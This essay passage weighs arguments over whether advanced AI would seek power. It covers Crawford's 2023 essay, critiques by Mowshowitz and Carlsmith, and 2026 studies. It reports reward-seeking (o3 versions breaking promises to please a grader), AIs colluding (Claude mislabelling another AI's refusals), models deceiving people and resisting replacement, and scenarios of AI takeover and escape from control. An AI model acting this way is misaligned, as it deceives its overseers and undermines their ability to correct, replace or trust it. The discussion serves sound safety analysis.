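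Some versions of mild optimization don't consider a plan's drawbacks. For example, an AI could accept the first plan it finds with at least a 99% chance of success. It would then have no reason to search for a better one, but it could still choose an extreme plan, because building a tireless helper would also meet that threshold. The AI needs some further reason to choose the ordinary plan.

The commenter's story makes two other assumptions that may not hold. It treats laziness as a separate block of code that the AI can switch off, but a trained network may have no such block. It also assumes that the AI doesn't care about human norms. An AI that cared even a little about what its owner would think of an unauthorized copy might decide that the last 0.125 points weren't worth it.

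### When power beats the alternatives

Joe Carlsmith, who wrote one of the 2022 reviews that Crawford searched for evidence, later concluded that he had left instrumental convergence too vague in some of his earlier work. In a 2025 essay from the series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, Carlsmith argues that for an AI to choose a "rogue" plan, one that gains power in problematic and unintended ways, it has to prefer the best such plan to its best non-rogue plan, and that having some incentive to seek power isn't enough.

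He compares this to an employee who is thinking of hacking her company's payment system. She has a 50% chance of getting away with $10 million, after which she would have to live under a false identity in another country. Her decision depends on how happy she is with her present job, how much she wants the money in those circumstances, how much she minds lying and stealing, and how bad it would be to get caught. One rough way to write the condition for going ahead is:

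p(G − I) + (1 − p)F > S

Here p is the chance of success, G is the value of what she would gain, I is how much she dislikes what she would have to do, F is the value of the outcome if she fails, and S is the value of carrying on as before.

For the paperclip AI, this condition is surprisingly demanding. With three checks, its expected score is 99.575 points out of a possible 100. If a failed grab for power would leave it with zero points, a grab would need more than a 99.575% chance of success to be worth attempting, even if it took no effort or resources and went against none of the AI's other motives.

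But the condition is easy to meet when taking power is very easy. Carlsmith thinks that much of the classic literature imagined a superintelligent AI that could take over the world by many routes and almost certainly succeed. If it disliked one route, it could probably find another. Even a slight advantage in having taken over could then be enough reason to do it. For the paperclip AI, a guaranteed takeover would be worthwhile if the AI lost less than 0.425 points by carrying it out.

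A good part of the disagreement between Crawford and the writers he criticizes comes from how hard they imagine takeover would be. Crawford imagines a vast project that would be absurd to undertake for the sake of a coffee, and he is right about any agent that would have to struggle to take over. The classic argument is about an agent that could do it easily and safely. Carlsmith finds it disturbingly plausible that the first superintelligent AI would have such an advantage if progress were extremely fast, but he doesn't think this is obvious, because other powerful AIs would already exist and people could use some of them to strengthen security and watch for misconduct. He is less hopeful about the wider problem, since those AIs might also seek power, separately or together.

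Carlsmith partly agrees with Crawford about the economics. He sees no strong commercial case for AIs that care about the unlimited future, and many useful tasks are too short for large-scale power-seeking to help. An AI that has ten minutes to finish a coding task may not have time to steal computing power and use it. But he expects people to want help with longer projects, such as growing a company over five years or managing retirement savings. An AI might also acquire an unlimited time horizon by accident, for instance if it came to interpret "harmlessness" as minimizing harm even in the distant future.

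### Pressure on an AI and pressure by an AI

The LessWrong commenter's main objection centers on the possibility of accidental goals. Crawford advises people not to put extreme optimization pressure on an AI. The commenter replied that people should worry instead about the pressure an AI applies to the world. In the button example, the AI wants another nine even though nobody is demanding it. An economic argument about what customers need doesn't show that the AI will want only that.

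The commenter agreed that nobody has an economic incentive to build an AI that kills everyone. But the commenter thought companies do have an incentive to build AIs that care about what happens in the future and can invent unusual ways to bring about the outcomes they want, because only such AIs could found companies or run research projects on their own. Scientific prestige is another incentive to build them. Since nobody can yet shape an AI's motivations with "surgical precision", these systems may end up with desires their developers never intended.

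The commenter mentioned having eaten about 40,000 meals and still wanting another, to show that a desire can be absurd and still possible. The comparison is imperfect because each meal meets a new need, while the thousandth check of a paperclip serves a need that has almost vanished. Hungry people also stop eating once they are full. But the comparison does support the modest claim that a desire can persist long after an outsider would think it satisfied. The commenter didn't claim that every advanced AI would seek power, and listed several ways to avoid it, such as building an AI that wants to follow human norms. But the commenter worried that nobody had a solid technical plan for building such an AI.

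The pressure training puts on an AI can affect the pressure the AI later applies, because training helps determine what it pursues. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) examined this in versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of reinforcement learning, which strengthens behavior that scores well. They asked whether the model was learning to do what its developers intended or whatever its grader, the automated process that scores its work, would reward. The two usually look the same because a good grader rewards the intended behavior.

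The researchers therefore separated what the grader rewards from what OpenAI's leadership prefers. They trained two copies of each version on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other learned the reverse. They then gave each copy a coding task that it could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

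| Stage of training | Broke the promise: grader rewards completion | Broke the promise: grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version's behavior depended far more on what it believed the grader wanted. In separate tests about coding style, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks, later versions also followed the grader's preference more when it conflicted with another authority's. The results changed comparatively little when the conflict was between other authorities, such as users and OpenAI's leadership. This makes it less likely that the later versions were simply quicker to act on any information in the documents.

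These versions of o3 had received no safety training, and the researchers tested them mainly on coding, so the figures don't describe o3 as the public used it. Pleasing a grader also differs from seeking power, because a model that wants a good score on the current task may have no use for resources afterward. But Højmark and colleagues warn that, in the extreme case, such a model might try to seize control of the reward process. Their method also can't show whether a model wants approval for its own sake or as a means to something else.

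This gives some support to Crawford, who warned that strong optimization pressure could push AIs into unpredictable failures. But it also weakens his argument from economic incentives. OpenAI had an obvious commercial reason to train o3 to code better, but that training seems to have also encouraged it to break promises for a grader's approval, which OpenAI had no commercial reason to want.

*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes a simple way this can happen. In a toy experiment, the reward depended only on an action's hidden quality. Training still made a second trait more common when it tended to accompany high quality, and rarer when it tended to accompany low quality. The changes closely followed the Price equation, a formula from evolutionary biology that relates the change in a trait's average to how strongly the trait is associated with success.

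Suppose an AI reserves extra computing power in 20% of its attempts at a task. Those attempts succeed 60% of the time, and the others 50%. If training makes each kind of attempt more common in proportion to its success, the share with extra computing power rises from 20% to about 23% in one round. It would rise even if the extra computing power did nothing and the AI just happened to reserve it when it was also being careful. But a trait that never appears in training can't spread this way, because there is nothing for the reward to strengthen.

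Højmark and colleagues expect further reinforcement learning to make models more likely to discover the strategy of tracking the grader's preferences and to rely on it, because it scores well across many environments. Gathering resources might be another such strategy if the training tasks let an AI take more than it needs and this improves its score before the task ends.

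## Who must be able to use AI safely, and what kind of agent it will be

Crawford aimed his essay at the claim that nobody can safely use a sufficiently advanced AI. A week before publishing it, on June 28, 2023, he proposed a four-level scale for such claims in *What does it mean for AI to be “safe”?* (Crawford, 2023). He thought people often talked past each other, with one calling AI safe because experts could handle it and another calling it dangerous because a criminal could do great harm with it. Both are right if AI is at one of the middle levels of the scale.

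| Level | Who can use the technology safely | Examples | What the level would mean for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No one | The most harmful chemicals, arguably the worst pathogens and weapons | Even the most carefully designed system takes over, so development should stop |
| 2 | People who take great care, usually trained professionals | Running a power plant, flying an airliner, prescribing drugs | Arguably, a few companies should control it and offer access online |
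| 3 | Anyone who isn't reckless or malicious | Driving a car, taking prescription drugs | The biggest risk is a terrorist group or a mad scientist |
| 4 | Everyone | Many household goods, anything passengers may take on a plane | The whole world needs better security |

In *What does it mean for AI to be “safe”?*, Crawford uses "safe" to mean acceptably safe, which depends on a society's standards and on how much harm is possible. He also treats safety as a property of a technology together with the laws and culture around it. A week later, he put AI at level 2 to 3, meaning that a trained professional, and perhaps a prudent layman, could use it safely.

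A society can survive a plane crash and learn from it, so the comparison with pilots and power plant operators is less reassuring if one AI failure could lead to a takeover. An expert would then have to be far more reliable than a pilot to count as using AI safely. Suppose 1,000 organizations each have a 99.9% chance of getting through a year without losing control of their AI, and their risks are independent. The chance that all of them succeed is only about 37%.

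### What changed between the draft and the essay

The draft that Crawford posted for comment has no safety scale, and in it he says he will argue against being "too concerned about power-seeking AI". In the published essay, he argues only against "this extreme view of the risk" and says that reckless or malicious use could still be unacceptably dangerous. He also added the hide-and-seek experiment and cut his claim that, for power-seeking, "we have nothing like" the many observed cases of reward hacking.

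The draft ends with six recommendations. Crawford kept the advice to limit optimization pressure and avoid unbounded goals, along with the warning that smarter systems will show human moral flaws. He cut the other four:

- Train AI to follow moral and legal rules, knowing that some systems will learn only not to get caught.
- Subject any AI with authority to the oversight, audits and laws that would apply to a person in its position.
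- Never give too much power to any one AI.
- Use AI to help with oversight, so that more intelligence goes into enforcing the rules than into breaking them.

The published essay therefore makes a narrower claim, but its approach gives less protection if that claim is wrong. Limits on an AI's goals reduce its reasons to seek power, while audits and divided authority can help even if it seeks power anyway.

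It is unclear whether Crawford's exchange with Mowshowitz prompted the new scale. Crawford began his reply to Mowshowitz by asking which levels of safety they were discussing, but he may already have had the scale in mind. The only firm dates are June 28 for the scale and July 5 for the essay. Crawford had first tried out the idea in a Twitter thread, and he thanked nine people for comments on the draft, including David Dalrymple (davidad), whose post had answered the coffee slogan.

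### Careful experts and their rivals

Crawford told Mowshowitz that he was mainly asking whether a prudent professional following best practices could use AI safely. He set aside what terrorists might do, or what would happen if companies released all their models to everyone. He chose this question because he thought the case for slowing or halting AI rested mostly on the claim that "literally no one on Earth" could use it safely.

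Crawford thought he and Mowshowitz might agree about the extremes. A cautious expert who balanced an AI's incentives probably wouldn't cause a takeover, while a reckless fool who put extreme pressure on a superintelligent agent might well cause a disaster. He thought problematic power-seeking was possible between those extremes, but not expected in most reasonable scenarios. Mowshowitz disagreed, and thought that if someone scaled up current methods to reach AGI, an AI with roughly human-level general ability, "even the most cautious user would fail".

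He also thought it would be "highly insufficient" to show that someone could use a superintelligent system safely. People would have to know how to do it and accept a loss of performance, probably a very large one, often called the alignment tax. They would also have to make sure nobody else did things differently, and keep this up indefinitely. He saw nobody proposing a way to restrict access or competition enough, apart from those who wanted to slow AI down.

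Competition makes this harder. Mowshowitz expected AIs that don't seek power to "quickly become irrelevant" beside those that do, which gives owners a reason to allow power-seeking. An AI that wouldn't otherwise seek power also has a reason to, because it can't remain a humble assistant if a rival AI intends to kill it to make sure the rival's boss gets coffee.

How quickly careful developers fall behind depends on how much safety precautions slow their growth and whether the effect compounds. If precautions cut a company's annual growth from 50% to 40%, the company will be about half its rival's size after ten years. That is a serious disadvantage, but it doesn't make the company irrelevant. Mowshowitz's conclusion requires a much larger slowdown, or a rival that uses its lead to shut others out. Governments could also make carelessness unprofitable, as they do in aviation, if they can detect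 it.

Crawford's own scale somewhat supports such controls, since societies generally restrict level 2 technologies to trained professionals. If he is right about careful experts, he has answered one argument for a pause, but not Mowshowitz's argument about everyone else.

In the LessWrong discussion *What is the basis for a belief in power-seeking?*, one reader drew the same distinction, noting that "avoiding" power-seeking AI could mean not building it oneself, or it could mean preventing anyone from building it or preventing it from taking over. The reader thought the world needed the broader protection, and asked whether an AI that didn't seek power could safely help provide it.

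The essay's main critic in that discussion had considered only whether people could avoid building such an AI themselves, because that seemed to be Crawford's subject. But the critic would still "pretty strongly expect human extinction" even if technical progress brought powerful AI to level 2 or 3. The reader was surprised that the critic hadn't raised this with Crawford, since they didn't seem to disagree much about whether a careful developer could succeed.

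The critic also thought Crawford was rejecting a view that very few people held, because anyone who believes that every sufficiently advanced AI will seek power must also believe that alignment is impossible in principle. The critic named Roman Yampolskiy as an exception, but thought almost everyone else believed that a solution exists and that the difficulty is finding it and using it in time.

### Today's AI or today's methods

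Crawford describes level 1 as the view that "no one today can use it safely". The LessWrong critic found the word "today" confusing, because nearly everyone who worries about extinction worries about future AI. In 2023, someone could use ChatGPT without worry and still expect a much more capable successor to be uncontrollable.

Crawford probably meant something closer to the critic's own view. He adds that the danger would last until researchers develop alignment techniques "that are not yet known", which suggests that "today" refers to current knowledge. The extreme view would then be that nobody could safely use a sufficiently advanced AI with present methods, which is close to what Mowshowitz told him.

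But Crawford then writes that AI "is on level 2 to 3", in the present tense. Most of his opponents could agree if he meant the systems of 2023, but his conclusion was more controversial and had less evidence behind it if he meant much more capable ones. A technology's level can also change. An AI that experts can control now could be followed by one that they can't, unless their methods improve as quickly as AI's abilities.

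### An unfinished thought

Near the end of his reply to Mowshowitz, Crawford wrote that he suspected their real disagreement was about "the fundamental nature of these agents". He posted the comment by accident before finishing it, and said he needed to think more before he could explain what he meant.

Mowshowitz tried to guess what kind of AI Crawford had in mind. It might have something like common sense, or stop when a result was good enough. It might avoid disruptive actions because it was unsure of their effects. It might develop habits that kept it in check, as people do, or work out that humans didn't want it to seize power. Training might also never produce a plan that works only if many things go right. Mowshowitz thought each of these might be true, but expected another problem to follow in every case.

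On LessWrong, another reader suggested using an AI's understanding of people by instructing it to avoid surprising the user and to warn them before doing anything that would unexpectedly increase its own power. Someone replied that this would be a gamble, because an AI needs some goal while it is still learning about the world, and it might realize that it should escape human control before anyone gave it these instructions. The reader answered that language models already seemed to have some idea of what people find surprising. That is a fair point about understanding, but the AI also has to care enough about the instruction to follow it when power would be useful.

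In his 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, doubts that AI models single-mindedly pursue one narrow goal. If he is right, an AI's desire to finish a task may have to compete with other motives, such as honesty or concern for its users. A coffee robot with such motives could see that a takeover would slightly improve its chances of finishing its task and still not want one.

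Critics replied that the theory of power-seeking is about agents far more powerful than today's models. One critic thought that Amodei was failing to generalize about how the world works, and that some early powerful AIs might miss the same lessons. A defender of Amodei's position answered that an AI trained for programming wouldn't have missed the lesson; its training would have shaped it differently. An agent can know that power is useful without being inclined to seek it, as in Thorstad's bank robbery example.

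The experiments on current models partly support Amodei. Models have acted on what looked like moral objections, loyalty to values they share and a wish to avoid replacement, and it is hard to describe all of these as the pursuit of one goal. But several of these motives led the models to deceive people or take decisions away from them. Having many motives makes an AI safer only if the motives against taking control are strong enough to outweigh the others. By Carlsmith's reasoning, they would have to be especially strong in an AI that could take over easily.

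### What Crawford has written since

In 2025, Crawford published *The Techno-Humanist Manifesto*, a book about progress, in instalments. One instalment, *AI can dramatically expand human agency*, describes a future in which people manage AI workers and eventually act as a board of directors for the whole economy. Much of the advice he cut from the 2023 draft reappears there. He says people should audit AIs that act on their own, let AIs report dangerous requests, and rely on law enforcement to stop "rogue actors", including AIs acting alone.

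He also wants AIs to check one another's work, but he warns that they might collude. An AI might decline to report a copy of itself, so he recommends using a variety of models. Three independent auditors that each catch 90% of misconduct would together miss only 0.1% of it, while three copies with the same blind spots could miss as much as 10%. In the 2026 experiment, Claude mislabelled another AI's refusals in order to protect values they shared, which suggests that collusion is a realistic worry.

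Crawford's managers can also "fire" an AI and replace it with a different model. This works only if the AI accepts being replaced, and according to the instrumental convergence argument, it may not. Crawford describes AI workers as "every manager's dream employee", diligent and willing to do whatever they are asked. He also calls for audits and law enforcement, so he doesn't assume they will always behave this way, but he doesn't explain how people would keep control of an AI that could defeat those checks.

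In *We Want Your Stories About the AI Frontier*, the Roots of Progress Institute, which Crawford founded, invited writers to contribute to "Intelligence Age", a series about how AI might change particular industries. The series assumes that AI will improve rapidly but won't have "qualitatively superhuman intelligence", so a human with enough time could in theory do any single task it does. This assumption largely sets aside the kind of AI that most worries MIRI, although a very large number of fast, human-level agents might also be hard to control.

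OpenAI funded the series but had no right to preview or vet the articles. One reader still found the grant awkward, and wondered whether people at OpenAI, if they expected AGI soon, were trying to avoid regulation by paying for articles that assumed slower progress. The reader also thought it would be bad if funders supported only people who agreed with them.

By early 2026, Crawford was using the kind of goal-directed system he had expected in 2023. Crawford (2026) describes coding agents that make a plan, carry it out, check the result and try again until they succeed. He ran three or four at a time and compared them to very smart junior engineers "operating like cowboys". One persuaded him not to write a product specification and then wrote no automated tests. He doubted that people without his years of experience could build a complex app this way. His concern was software quality, but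 the tool he described worked best under professional supervision.

The later newsletter titles that The Roots of Progress (2026) listed, from April to September, are mostly about jobs, fellowships, events and American history. In May, Crawford (2026) covered AI alongside stagnation and populism in *What is happening in the world*, which he called an informal and "mostly off-the-cuff" talk. The absence of a new essay on power-seeking doesn't show whether he has changed his mind.

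He had commented more directly in February. *The Hot Mess of AI*, a paper by Anthropic researchers, had suggested that powerful AI might more often fail incoherently, in ways that resemble industrial accidents, than by relentlessly pursuing the wrong goal. Crawford thought people had underrated such accidents. He had described one when Babcock asked him about the risk of a sudden leap in AI abilities (*All of James Babcock's Comments + Replies*). Crawford called AI safety "a real issue" but thought a different catastrophe more likely, in which AI would gradually take over running markets, factories and transport, and then an unfamiliar situation would set off a chain of failures worse than the Great Depression.

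But he doubted that the Anthropic finding would hold as AI improved. He wrote that developers were rapidly making AI more coherent, and that a more coherent AI would be better able to "optimize the wrong goal". He saw no reason to find the classic misalignment scenario "any less worrying than before". He didn't say how worrying he had found it before, so the remark is compatible with his 2023 view that power-seeking was unproven but that people should be prepared for it.
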